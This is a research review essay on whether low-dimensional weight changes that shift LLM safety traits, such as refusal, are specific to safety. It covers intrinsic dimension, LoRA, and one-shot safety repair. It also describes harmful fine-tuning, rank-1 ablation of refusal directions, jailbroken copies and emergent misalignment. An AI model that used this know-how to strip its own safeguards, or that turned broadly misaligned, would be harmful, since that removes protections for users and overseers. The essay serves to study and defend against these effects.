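# Experiments to test whether low-dimensional trait shifts are specific to safety

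## Low-dimensional trait shifts and the explanations for them

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its output depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training also gives a model traits, which are dispositions that appear across many prompts, such as refusing harmful requests or flattering the user. Further training can change how often the model shows a trait, and this change is called a trait shift. The shift is low-dimensional if moving the weights along a few independent directions is enough to produce it.

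Shifts in safety traits can be very low-dimensional. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) restored refusal in corrupted models with a single training example and concluded that safety occupies a very small subspace (the set of all combinations of some fixed directions). Researchers disagree about what such results show. One explanation is that safety traits are unusually compact. Another is that almost any fine-tuning of a large model is low-dimensional. A third is that the number of dimensions needed depends on whether the model could already behave in the desired way before fine-tuning.

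### Weights and fine-tuning

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices, grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. A square matrix of width 4,096, a common size in models with about seven billion weights, has 16.8 million entries. Pretraining, the long first stage, sets these entries by training the model to predict a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then continues training on a much smaller, chosen dataset. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so the update contains as many numbers as the model has weights.

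Supervised fine-tuning gives the model prompts $x$ together with finished responses $y$, and raises the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in the response. It minimises

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to the next token. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own responses and a reward function $R(y)$ scores them. Training then moves the weights along

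$$\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \cdot R(y),$$

which makes high-scoring responses more likely.

The choice between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning affects any count of dimensions. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that a supervised example carries information in every token, whereas an attempt scored by reward carries roughly one bit, regardless of its length. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning to reach the same performance. So if one team shifts a safety trait with one method and another team trains a skill with the other, their update sizes are not comparable.

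### Rank, singular values and LoRA

The singular value decomposition is the standard tool for asking how many directions a matrix really uses. It writes any matrix $A$ as a sum of simple pieces,

$$A = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

Each piece responds to one input direction $v_i$ and pushes the output along one direction $u_i$, with a strength given by its singular value $\sigma_i$. The rank is the number of pieces with non-zero strength. Keeping the $k$ strongest pieces gives the best approximation of rank $k$. If $E(k)$ is the share of the total squared strength in those pieces, the relative error is $\sqrt{1-E(k)}$. *Adaptive Capacity Allocation for Vision Language Action Fine-tuning* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2026) uses this standard result to choose ranks for robot controllers.

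An update with singular values 10, 3, 1 and 1 has rank 4, but the squares are 100, 9, 1 and 1, so the first piece holds 90% of the squared strength, or "energy". Stable rank measures this concentration by dividing the sum of the squares (the squared Frobenius norm) by the largest square, which here gives 111/100, or 1.11. Four equal singular values would give a stable rank of 4. Keeping only the first piece gives a fairly rough approximation of the update, with a relative error of about 31%, even though that piece holds 90% of the energy.

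Both numbers describe the update that a particular training run made. Ordinary training may add dimensions that the behaviour does not need, so the behaviour's sufficient dimension, the lowest dimension of any update that could have produced it, may be far lower.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, limits the rank in advance. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original matrix $W$ and train two thin matrices whose product is the update:

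$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ is $d \times k$, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, so the rank of the update $BA$ cannot exceed $r$. For a $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix, LoRA with $r = 1$ trains 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough for GPT-3, where the full rank is 12,288.

Rank is different from the number of trainable parameters, though the two are easy to confuse. Rank-1 LoRA applied throughout an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model still trains about three million parameters. The claim that a rank-1 update broke the model's safety is therefore much weaker than the claim that changing a single parameter did.

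### Intrinsic dimension

*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) introduces the stricter count with a toy problem. It has 1,000 weights in ten groups of a hundred, and the weights in the first group must sum to 1, those in the second to 2, and so on up to 10. These are only ten conditions, so from any solution one can move in 990 independent directions without breaking any of them. The intrinsic dimension is 1,000 minus 990, or 10.

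Nobody can do this subtraction for a real network, so Li and colleagues measure the quantity by experiment. They write the weights as

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pv, \qquad v \in \mathbb{R}^d.$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the starting point, $P$ is a fixed random matrix, and $v$ is a list of $d$ numbers, initially all zero. Training may change only $v$. The experimenter raises $d$ until training succeeds, which in the toy problem happens at $d = 10$, as expected. For real tasks, "success" means reaching 90% of the performance of unrestricted training, and the smallest $d$ that achieves this is called $d_{90}$. Li and colleagues chose 90% because the $d$ needed to match the baseline fully varied widely with small effects, though the 90% threshold also has problems when comparing different tasks. A small network for reading handwritten digits, with 199,210 weights, had a $d_{90}$ of about 750.

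$P$ must be random because a line drawn from $\theta_0$ to a solution that training has already found would give every task dimension one, with distance along the line as the only parameter. A random subspace is chosen without knowing where the solutions are, so it can succeed only if they are plentiful enough for it to meet one. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) defines the intrinsic dimension as the smallest $d$ at which a random flat of dimension $d$ meets the set of solutions with probability one. It also proves that if the set of solutions is bounded, this definition gives the full number of weights, however simple the task. Practical measurements avoid this problem by accepting near-solutions, so their results depend on the tolerance. The results also depend on the optimiser, since gradient descent may fail to find a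 solution that the subspace contains.

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, brought the method to pretrained language models. Their $\theta_0$ was the pretrained model, so $d_{90}$ measured the cost of fine-tuning alone. They used BERT and RoBERTa, two families of text-classifying models from 2018 and 2019, on two tasks: judging whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC, about 3,700 training pairs) and whether two questions mean the same (QQP, about 363,000). For each model and task they ran 100 trainings, with $d$ spaced logarithmically from 10 to 10,000, and tried four learning rates in every one. If full fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy, the target was 76.5%. A plain random matrix for the largest model would have filled 1.42 terabytes at $d = 1{,}000$, so they substituted a structured random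 transform. In their better variant, they also spent one of the $d$ parameters per layer on scaling that layer's share of the update. That variant gave these estimates of $d_{90}$:

| Model | Paraphrase task (MRPC) | Question task (QQP) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

RoBERTa-Large has 355 million weights, and about 200 numbers were enough to adapt it to the paraphrase task. That 200 is an upper bound, since a better projection might need fewer.

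Aghajanyan and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer dimensions on the paraphrase task, a trend they saw across eight model families. They could not run the cleaner experiment of pretraining the same kind of model at every size, but they did retrain RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measure $d_{90}$ on six datasets as pretraining went on. It fell steadily and was always lower for easy tasks than for hard ones. Morris and colleagues found the same trend in the newer Qwen2.5 models, where larger models needed fewer parameters to reach 95% of peak performance.

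None of these tasks is related to safety. On the same paraphrase task, $d_{90}$ differs nearly eightfold between the worst and best models in the table. A low $d_{90}$ for a safety trait therefore means little unless we know what else the same model can learn in as few dimensions.

### Three hypotheses about one ratio

The natural quantity to argue about is therefore a ratio:

$$R = \frac{d_{90}(\text{matched control task})}{d_{90}(\text{safety trait})}.$$

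The control task is a behaviour that is unrelated to safety but resembles the safety trait in everything else that affects how many dimensions a shift takes. The experimenter measures both on the same model, in the same way. If shifting the safety trait takes 100 dimensions and shifting the control takes 300, $R$ is 300/100 = 3.

If the safety-specific hypothesis is right, safety traits need fewer dimensions than otherwise matched behaviours, so $R$ should be clearly above 1. If the generic hypothesis is right, fine-tuning a pretrained model is low-dimensional in general and safety traits need no fewer dimensions than matched behaviours, so $R$ should be about 1 or lower.

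The generic hypothesis does not require all fine-tuning to need the same rank, and in practice the rank varies. Kim and colleagues found that a seven-billion-weight language model came close to full fine-tuning at rank 4 or 8, while a robot-control model needed a rank of about 128. Comparing a safety trait with a robot-control task would therefore give a large $R$ that is not evidence about safety, which is why the comparison has to be matched.

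The third possibility is that the size of the change needed depends on what the model can already do. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren et al., 2026) distinguishes eliciting an ability the model already has from teaching it one it lacks, and points out that the model may get the same score before training in either case. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and its fully fine-tuned version. *Bits That Count* reports that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance.

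Safety traits look like good candidates for elicitation. A chat model that no longer refuses can presumably still write a refusal, and one that refuses can often still write the harmful answer, so fine-tuning only has to change which of the two the model produces. If so, the ratio $R$ should depend on the difference in prior ability. It will be large when refusal is compared with a skill the model has to learn from scratch, and about 1 when refusal is compared with another behavior the model can already produce but normally doesn't, such as answering formally.

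The main risk of a poorly matched control is that it makes an effect of prior ability look specific to safety. A researcher who compares refusal with new arithmetic skills may find $R = 20$ and attribute it to safety, when prior ability would have produced the same ratio. With a properly matched control, the prior-ability and generic explanations both predict a ratio near 1, and only the safety-specific hypothesis predicts a higher one. To separate the prior-ability explanation from the generic one, the experimenter has to vary prior ability deliberately and check whether $R$ changes with it.

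### Why a small number is not evidence by itself

How much should it move anyone to learn that a safety shift took few parameters? Bayes' rule gives the answer. For the safety-specific hypothesis $S$, the generic hypothesis $G$ and an observation $E$,

$$\frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(G \mid E)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(G)} \times \frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(E \mid G)}.$$

The last factor, the likelihood ratio, determines how much the evidence changes the odds. Let $E$ be "the shift took fewer than 1,000 parameters". Suppose someone who believes $S$ gives $E$ a probability of 0.95, and someone who believes $G$ gives it 0.90, having seen that tasks about paraphrases and questions took 207 and 774 parameters. These probabilities are invented, but it is hard to find reasonable ones that would change the conclusion. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so a reader who started at even odds should now give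 $S$ a probability of 51%. $E$ is just as likely under the prior-ability view, so it isn't evidence against that view either.

Ten independent observations of this sort would raise the reader's credence in $S$ to only 63%, and ten papers that reuse the same few models and safety datasets would raise it less because they are far from independent. Finding that a well-matched control needs at least three times as many dimensions as the safety trait would be stronger evidence. If this result has probability 0.6 under $S$ and 0.05 under $G$, the likelihood ratio is 12, and one experiment would raise credence in $S$ from 50% to 92%.

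All three hypotheses predict low-dimensional shifts, so finding them doesn't help distinguish between the hypotheses. The shifts do count against the view, which is not part of any of the three hypotheses, that changing a model's safety behaviour requires extensive changes to its weights.

### Small and distinct are different properties

People who speak of a "safety subspace" often mean both that it is small and that it is distinct from the subspaces other tasks use. Either can be true without the other. If refusal and arithmetic depend on the same five directions, the safety subspace is small but shared. It could also be distinct but large, for example if refusal uses 2,000 directions of a 4,096-dimensional space and arithmetic uses 2,000 others orthogonal to them.

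Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, ran the most direct test of whether safety subspaces are distinct, using five Llama and Qwen models with up to seven billion weights. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version, which had been trained for good behaviour. They then decomposed the difference into singular directions and took the strongest ones as a candidate safety subspace. They built a second candidate from training on safe responses only. Then they fine-tuned the models on maths problems or harmful answers and kept only the part of each update that lay inside a candidate subspace.

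Harmful updates and maths updates put the same share of their squared size into the subspace. If the subspace were specific to safety, the harmful updates should have put in a larger share. Keeping the strongest directions preserved more of both the maths gain and the harmfulness than keeping random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model's sensitivity along these directions is general rather than specific to safety.

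They also tried the reverse, training on a mixture with 20% harmful data and deleting the part of the update inside the subspace. Harmfulness fell, but no faster than when they deleted random directions, and maths performance fell faster. Finally, they measured the overlap between pairs of updates on a scale from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (identical). Safety updates and harmful updates were never the most similar pair, though they ought to be closely related.

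*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that safety training with LoRA produces updates almost at right angles to the model's own main directions, with a similarity typically under 0.1, against more than 0.4 for full fine-tuning. This conflicts with the result from Ponkshe and colleagues less than the titles suggest, because they compared safety updates with updates for other tasks, while the LoRA result compares them with the existing weights. The LoRA result also suggests that the distinctness of safety updates may depend as much on the training method as on safety.

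Overlap between subspaces should be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two random 20-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space have an expected overlap of 20/4,096, or about 0.5%, so near-zero overlap is weak evidence that safety has its own subspace. Overlap far above chance is more informative because it shows that two tasks share directions.

Ponkshe and colleagues' negative result does not constrain $R$, because a safety shift could need a third of the dimensions of its matched control and still lie entirely within directions that maths training also uses. The result also covers only linear subspaces derived from the updates ordinary training makes, which may not be the smallest that would suffice.

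### What hangs on the answer

Several defences against harmful fine-tuning rely on the idea of a safety subspace. *LoX* (2025), for example, defines it as the span of the strongest directions in the alignment update, on the hypothesis that later fine-tuning damages safety by counteracting them. Other defences project each new update away from the protected directions. This approach works best if the subspace is small, so that it restricts the user's training very little, and distinct, so that the blocked directions are of no use to the user. If Ponkshe and colleagues are right that the subspace is not distinct, protecting safety in this way reduces performance on the new task.

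Even a subspace with both properties may be hard to defend. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that harmless fine-tuning can start out at right angles to the sensitive directions and then curve into them. In their model, the drift into the subspace grows with the square of training time $t$, and the damage grows with the square of the drift, hence with $t^4$. The theorem covers only early training and assumes that the aligned model starts at an exact optimum, so the exponent may not hold more generally. Even if it doesn't, a defence that chooses its protected directions only once, at the start, may still fail.

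Training may fail to find the subspace even when it is small. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) notes that LoRA should be ideal for safety training, given the evidence that safety is low-rank, but reports that in practice it consistently does worse than full fine-tuning. The paper attributes this to safety directions being entangled with unrelated concepts.

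The experiments also bear on how deeply a model holds its values. Even if one example can restore refusal, refusal may be more than a thin layer over what the model would otherwise do. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation and safety failures, accepts that researchers have traced some refusal behaviour to localised components, but denies that this makes safety as a whole "merely an appended filter". If the matched control shows that changing tone or format takes as few dimensions as changing refusal, the small number would reflect how fine-tuning works in general, and showing that the values are shallow would require other evidence. The practical danger would remain under either hypothesis, because anyone could still remove the safeguard with almost no effort.

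## The view that safety traits are unusually compact

Safety traits might plausibly need fewer dimensions than other behaviours. A model does nearly the same thing when it refuses to write malware as when it refuses to write a racist speech, so one internal mechanism could serve every harmful topic. Arithmetic seems different, because different problems need different steps. Researchers have looked for such a mechanism in the activations, gradients and weights of chat models, and in nearly every case they found a low-dimensional structure. This is strong evidence that safety traits are compact, but much weaker evidence that they are *more* compact than other behaviours, because few of the studies measured another behaviour in the same way.

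### One refusal direction, then several

The idea took hold through work on activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token as text passes through its layers. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in the activations controls refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), which uses the same method, gives the calculation. The experimenter collects prompts that the model refuses ($\mathcal{R}$) and prompts that it answers ($\mathcal{N}$), averages the activations $h$ at one layer over each set, and subtracts:

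$$r = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{R}} h(x) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{N}} h(x).$$

Let $\hat r$ be $r$ scaled to length 1. Adding a multiple of $\hat r$ to the activations pushes the model towards refusing. Removing the part of $h$ that lies along $\hat r$, which leaves $h - (\hat r^\top h)\hat r$, pushes the model towards complying.

If a matrix $W$ adds its output $Wx$ to the activations, removing the component along $\hat r$ from that output is the same as replacing $W$ with $W - \hat r(\hat r^\top W)$, a rank-1 change. So if one direction controls refusal, a rank-1 update to each such matrix is enough to switch refusal off.

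Later work found more than one refusal direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports "cones" of up to five dimensions in every model tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. A cone here is a set of perpendicular directions chosen so that any mixture of them with non-negative weights also controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Typical pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were almost at right angles. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude, so most of these directions are clearly related but not the same. Steering along any of them still led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

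This barely weakens the compact view. Five directions out of several thousand is still very few, and if each can shift refusal by itself, the sufficient dimension may still be one. The harder problem is that the subtraction above gives a direction for any two sets of prompts. To show that refusal is unusually compact, someone would have to repeat the search with another contrast, such as formal and casual replies, and find that it takes more directions.

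### Repairing a model with one example

The one-example repair that Zhang and colleagues describe in *Safety at One Shot* is probably the most striking result in favour of compactness. They fine-tuned chat models on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. Then they trained each damaged model for ten epochs on a single exchange, in which a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the assistant declines. Attack success is the percentage of harmful test prompts that the model failed to refuse:

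| Model | Before | After harmful fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

All three models ended up slightly safer than they began. The repair worked about as well after 1,000 harmful examples as after 100, and it barely reduced the models' other abilities. A Llama model trained on school maths mixed with harmful examples scored 84.7% on maths both before and after its repair.

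Zhang and colleagues used an algorithm to choose the example from 256 candidates. It looked for a refusal that would restore the original model's behaviour on harmful prompts without changing its task answers. Refusals about particular topics worked less well than very general ones. On a damaged Llama 2 7B with an attack success rate of 95.2%, a refusal to write malware lowered the rate to 16.4% and a refusal to write hate speech lowered it to 12.4%, while three very general refusals each lowered it to 0.3% or less.

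Training on even one example can change every weight. To argue that the change is low-dimensional, Zhang and colleagues examined the safety gradient, which is the direction in weight space that most quickly alters the probability of the refusal. They decomposed the gradient for each weight matrix into singular directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest 20 directions held 92% of the gradient's energy, and in the other three models they held 86% to 95%. Keeping only those 20 directions in the Llama model would still leave a relative error of $\sqrt{1 - 0.92}$, or 28%.

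They also compared the gradient from a single general refusal with the average gradient over the whole safety set. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between their main directions was 0.75 to 0.94. Different refusals push the weights in nearly the same direction, which is a good explanation of why one example can replace many.

The claim about dimension comes from an edit to the weights. Instead of training, Zhang and colleagues added

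$$\Delta W = -\alpha\,\eta \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top,$$

which is one step against the safety gradient, cut down to its $k$ strongest pieces. Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. They conclude that the intrinsic dimension of safety is below 20, since $k = 20$ restored the original level of safety, though an appendix describes the refusal rate as nearly matching the original at $k = 50$.

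Neither number is an intrinsic dimension in the sense of $d_{90}$, because these directions come from a gradient that already points towards refusing, rather than being chosen at random. Also, $k$ applies to each matrix separately, so if the edit covers all seven matrices in each of a model's 32 layers, $k = 20$ means 4,480 pieces.

When the correction strength $\alpha$ was well below 0.8, the models stayed fairly unsafe. Above 1.2, they began to refuse harmless requests, so their task performance fell quickly. Pushing further along these directions therefore looks more like increasing a general tendency to refuse than improving the model's judgement of what is harmful.

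Zhang and colleagues write that safety gradients have the "highest" concentration of energy, but they report only safety gradients. To support the comparison, they would need the same figures for examples of other behaviours, such as a database query or a polite greeting. The omission is serious because the number of tokens in an example limits the rank of its gradient, whatever the example is about.

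Their theory has the same gap. They prove that gradient descent reaches a loss within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum $L^*$ in a number of steps of order

$$r \cdot \frac{\ell}{\mu} \cdot \log \frac{L(\theta_0) - L^*}{\varepsilon},$$

where $r$ is the effective rank of the loss's curvature, $\ell$ bounds the sharpest curvature, and $\mu$ measures how reliably the loss keeps sloping towards its minimum. The number of weights does not appear, which fits their finding that repairs took at most ten epochs in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. But a low $r$ is an assumption of the theorem, and the proof doesn't use anything about safety. The bound would hold equally for any task with concentrated curvature.

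### Adding refusals at rank 1

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, limited the rank of the update from the start. They worked with reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering and often lose some of their safety training while learning to do so. Developers can train refusals back in, but this tends to make reasoning worse, an effect researchers call the safety tax.

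Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained three such models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, on harmful requests paired with refusals. Full fine-tuning made the models safe but lowered their scores in maths, science and coding. Rank-1 LoRA made them about as safe and kept their reasoning close to its original level. Among the ranks they tried on the 14-billion-weight model, rank 1 gave the best trade-off between safety and reasoning on competition maths, and close to the best on science questions.

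They could shrink the update further by adapting only one type of matrix, the "up-projection", in 16 of the model's 48 layers, with only a slight loss on coding. Each of these matrices is 5,120 by 13,824, so a rank-1 update trains 18,944 numbers per matrix, or about 303,000 in total. That is a tiny fraction of the model's 14 billion parameters, but still hundreds of times the $d_{90}$ of 774 that Aghajanyan and colleagues found for RoBERTa-Large on the question task.

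Full fine-tuning on the same refusals produced updates with a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most of the 14-billion-weight model's layers. So ordinary training used dozens of directions for a behaviour that one direction per matrix could produce. This is good evidence that an ordinary update can have a much higher rank than the behaviour requires. The extra directions may also interfere with weights needed for reasoning, which might explain why full fine-tuning hurts it.

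Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain the interference with a regression problem simple enough to solve. A single matrix starts as $\Theta_{\text{base}}$, which is perfect for an old task (reasoning), and then trains on a new task (refusing) whose correct matrix is $\Theta_{\text{new}}$. The two tasks use perpendicular input directions, but each task's inputs contain a little noise in the other's directions. During training on refusals, the directions used for reasoning carry only noise, so any weight on them adds error. Unrestricted training removes that weight, and the model loses its ability to reason.

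An update of limited rank $r$ goes first where it reduces the error most. Under the paper's assumptions, learning to refuse reduces the error more than removing noise does, so it takes priority and uses up $r_{\text{new}}$ directions, the rank of $\Theta_{\text{new}}$. Any directions left over then start to erase the old task, strongest parts first. Xue and Mirzasoleiman call the surplus the overshoot, $\Delta = \max(r - r_{\text{new}}, 0)$, and prove that

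$$L_{\text{base}} \le C \cdot \frac{\Delta}{s(\Theta_{\text{base}})} + \text{small terms},$$

where $s$ is the stable rank and $C$ is the loss of a model that always answers zero.

Suppose refusing has rank 1 and the experimenter chooses $r = 4$, so the overshoot is 3. If the old task has a stable rank of 118.5, one of the values in the paper's simulations, the loss on that task is at most about $3/118.5$ of $C$, or 2.5%. With a stable rank of 15.5, the limit rises to 19%. With a stable rank of 1.2, the limit exceeds $C$, so the theorem provides no guarantee.

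Another of their theorems shows that an update of rank $r$ leaves a loss of at least $C(1 - r/s(\Theta_{\text{new}}))$ on the new task, so a rank-1 update leaves at least 90% of the loss on a task with a stable rank of 10. The recipe should therefore work when the new task is low-rank and the old one is high-rank. Xue and Mirzasoleiman base the claim that refusing is low-rank on the work on refusal directions and their own success at rank 1, not on their theory.

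They tested the other half of the prediction on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model that does not do long reasoning. LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off between safety and performance. Their explanation is that following instructions is simpler than reasoning, so it plausibly has fewer dimensions and tolerates overshoot less well.

This may be right, but they did not measure the dimension of either ability, and there are two difficulties. First, the instruction-tuned model was about a tenth to a fifth the size of the reasoning models, and Aghajanyan and colleagues found that smaller models tend to need more dimensions for the same task. Second, the overshoot in the theory is zero at rank 1, since any nonzero matrix has a rank of at least 1. Rank 1 was the paper's default, so by the theorem it should have done almost no harm, however simple the old task was. A real network gets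 a rank-1 update in many matrices at once, and the total may exceed what refusing needs, but the theory covers only a single matrix.

The reasoning benchmarks measure how much of an old skill the model kept, so they are not control tasks. A control would show how many dimensions it takes to train a different behaviour, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman's main experiments don't include one. Hu and colleagues had already found that rank 1 or 2 could be enough for GPT-3 on tasks unrelated to safety, so the generic hypothesis also roughly predicts success at rank 1.

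### Emergent misalignment

Refusing is a simple response, and perhaps any equally simple response would be as compact. Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad data leads to broad misbehaviour, is harder to explain this way because it affects a model's behaviour on many kinds of question. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when a model they had trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers on unrelated subjects. Training on bad medical advice or risky financial advice has the same effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark paper, cites Turner and colleagues (2025) for the finding that a single rank-1 adapter is enough to cause emergent misalignment.

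Soligo and colleagues (2026) proposed that a model trained only on bad medical advice becomes bad in general because the general solution is easier to learn than the narrow one. According to the forum post *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, they found that a generally misaligned solution consistently reaches a lower loss on the narrow data. The narrow solution has to give bad advice about medicine while still giving good advice about everything else, whereas the general one only has to give bad advice. The training data covers only medicine, so the model gets no reward for good answers on other subjects.

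Two later papers fit this account. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to steer training towards a narrow solution by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong run that stayed better aligned on broad questions at a similar or lower training loss. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) finds that the amount of misalignment depends on the rank of the update. It suggests that a low-rank update has too little capacity to build a separate circuit for the narrow skill, so training instead uses a direction for a misaligned persona that the model already has, which needs less capacity.

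If this is right, a very broad safety trait depends on something close to a single direction, which is about as compact as a trait can be. But Soligo and colleagues compared two misaligned solutions, one broad and one narrow, so their result doesn't show whether safety differs from other subjects. A harmless habit might spread just as easily. For example, a model that learns at rank 1 to answer medical questions in archaic English might well start using archaic English for everything.

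*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* pairs each dataset that causes misalignment with a matched benign one. This is the right kind of control, but the paper measures the change in behaviour rather than the number of dimensions behind it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also raises some doubt about how robust the phenomenon is. It reports that the phenomenon is very sensitive to minor properties of the training data, and that its apparently instant reversal was largely an artefact of response length.

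### Sensitive directions in weight space

The bad-advice datasets also appear in the work of Springer and colleagues, who define compactness by sensitivity. Their question is which directions of change in the weights do the most damage to safe behaviour. For a small change $\Delta\theta$ to an aligned model, the damage is approximately

$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta.$$

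The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how strongly each direction of change alters the probabilities of the model's safe responses. If only $d$ of its eigenvalues are large, only movement along the corresponding $d$ directions does much harm. Those directions span the sensitive subspace.

A random update would lie almost entirely outside such a subspace. On average, the share of its squared length that falls inside is $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of sensitive directions and $n$ is the number of weights. With 20 sensitive directions and three billion weights, this is less than one part in a hundred million. Yet fine-tuning on harmless data often damages safety, so something must push its updates toward the sensitive directions.

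Springer and colleagues' answer is the Alignment Instability Condition, which has three parts. Sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, the new task's gradient $g$ starts out nearly perpendicular to them, and the curvature of the new task's loss bends the path of training towards them. The bending appears when one expands the path in training time $t$:

$$\theta(t) - \theta(0) = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}(\nabla g)\,g + \dots$$

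The first term has only a small component in the sensitive subspace, so the second term soon dominates there. This makes the drift proportional to $t^2$ and hence the damage proportional to $t^4$.

To check the first part of the condition, Springer and colleagues estimated $F$ from 100 safe responses and found that its eigenvalues fall off steeply in layer after layer. They also point out that networks typically have spectra of this shape. If so, the first part would hold for most skills, not only safety. The small sample also contributes to the steep fall-off. If each response supplies one gradient, the estimate can have at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, whatever the responses are about.

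They then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets. A judge model rated the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. These are the average ratings after full fine-tuning:

| Dataset | Category | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| SamSum (dialogue summaries) | Benign | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| Alpaca Random 100 (instructions) | Benign | 2.92 | 1.76 |
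| GSM8K Random 100 (maths) | Benign | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| Alpaca Top 100 | Seemingly benign | 3.68 | 3.70 |
| Risky financial advice | Seemingly benign | 3.78 | 3.82 |
| Bad medical advice | Seemingly benign | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| Pure Bad | Harmful | 3.98 | 4.51 |

For each fine-tuned model they also computed an overlap score, $\delta^\top F \delta$, where $\delta$ is the change in a weight matrix, randomly projected down to 4,096 numbers. The two bad-advice datasets scored much like the openly harmful one, and the benign datasets scored substantially lower. So the score can flag some dangerous datasets without asking the model harmful questions.

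The link between overlap score and harmfulness has clear exceptions. Alpaca Top 100, a set of ordinary instructions picked out by a gradient-matching method, did about as much damage as the bad advice, but its overlap score didn't stand out from those of the benign datasets. Maths problems were in the low-overlap group, yet they brought the Qwen model to 3.42, not far below the openly harmful data. With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suspect that LoRA introduces new dominant directions that the original $F$ does not capture.

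The score also combines an update's direction with its size. Doubling an update quadruples its score, so a dataset that moves the weights further scores higher even if it moves them in no special direction. These scores also don't show whether the overlap is specific to safety. Testing that would require a second $F$, computed from a skill such as summarising, because harmful training might overlap with that one just as much. Ponkshe and colleagues compared shares rather than raw sizes and found no difference between harmful and maths updates.

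### Deleting the weights behind harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) made the most serious attempt at a control in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They set a very small number of weights to zero and looked at which abilities the models lost, rather than fine-tuning them to shift a trait.

To choose the weights, they took harmful answers from jailbroken copies of each model, meaning copies whose refusals they had disabled. For every weight $W_{ij}$ they calculated

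$$I_{ij} = W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}},$$

where $L$ is the negative log-probability of the harmful answer. Setting $W_{ij}$ to zero changes $L$ by roughly $-I_{ij}$, so a strongly negative score marks a weight that helps to produce the answer. They ranked the weights by this score, spared those that also mattered for ordinary instructions, and deleted the rest of the top group. This came to between 0.0005% and 0.001% of all parameters, or about 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with eight billion.

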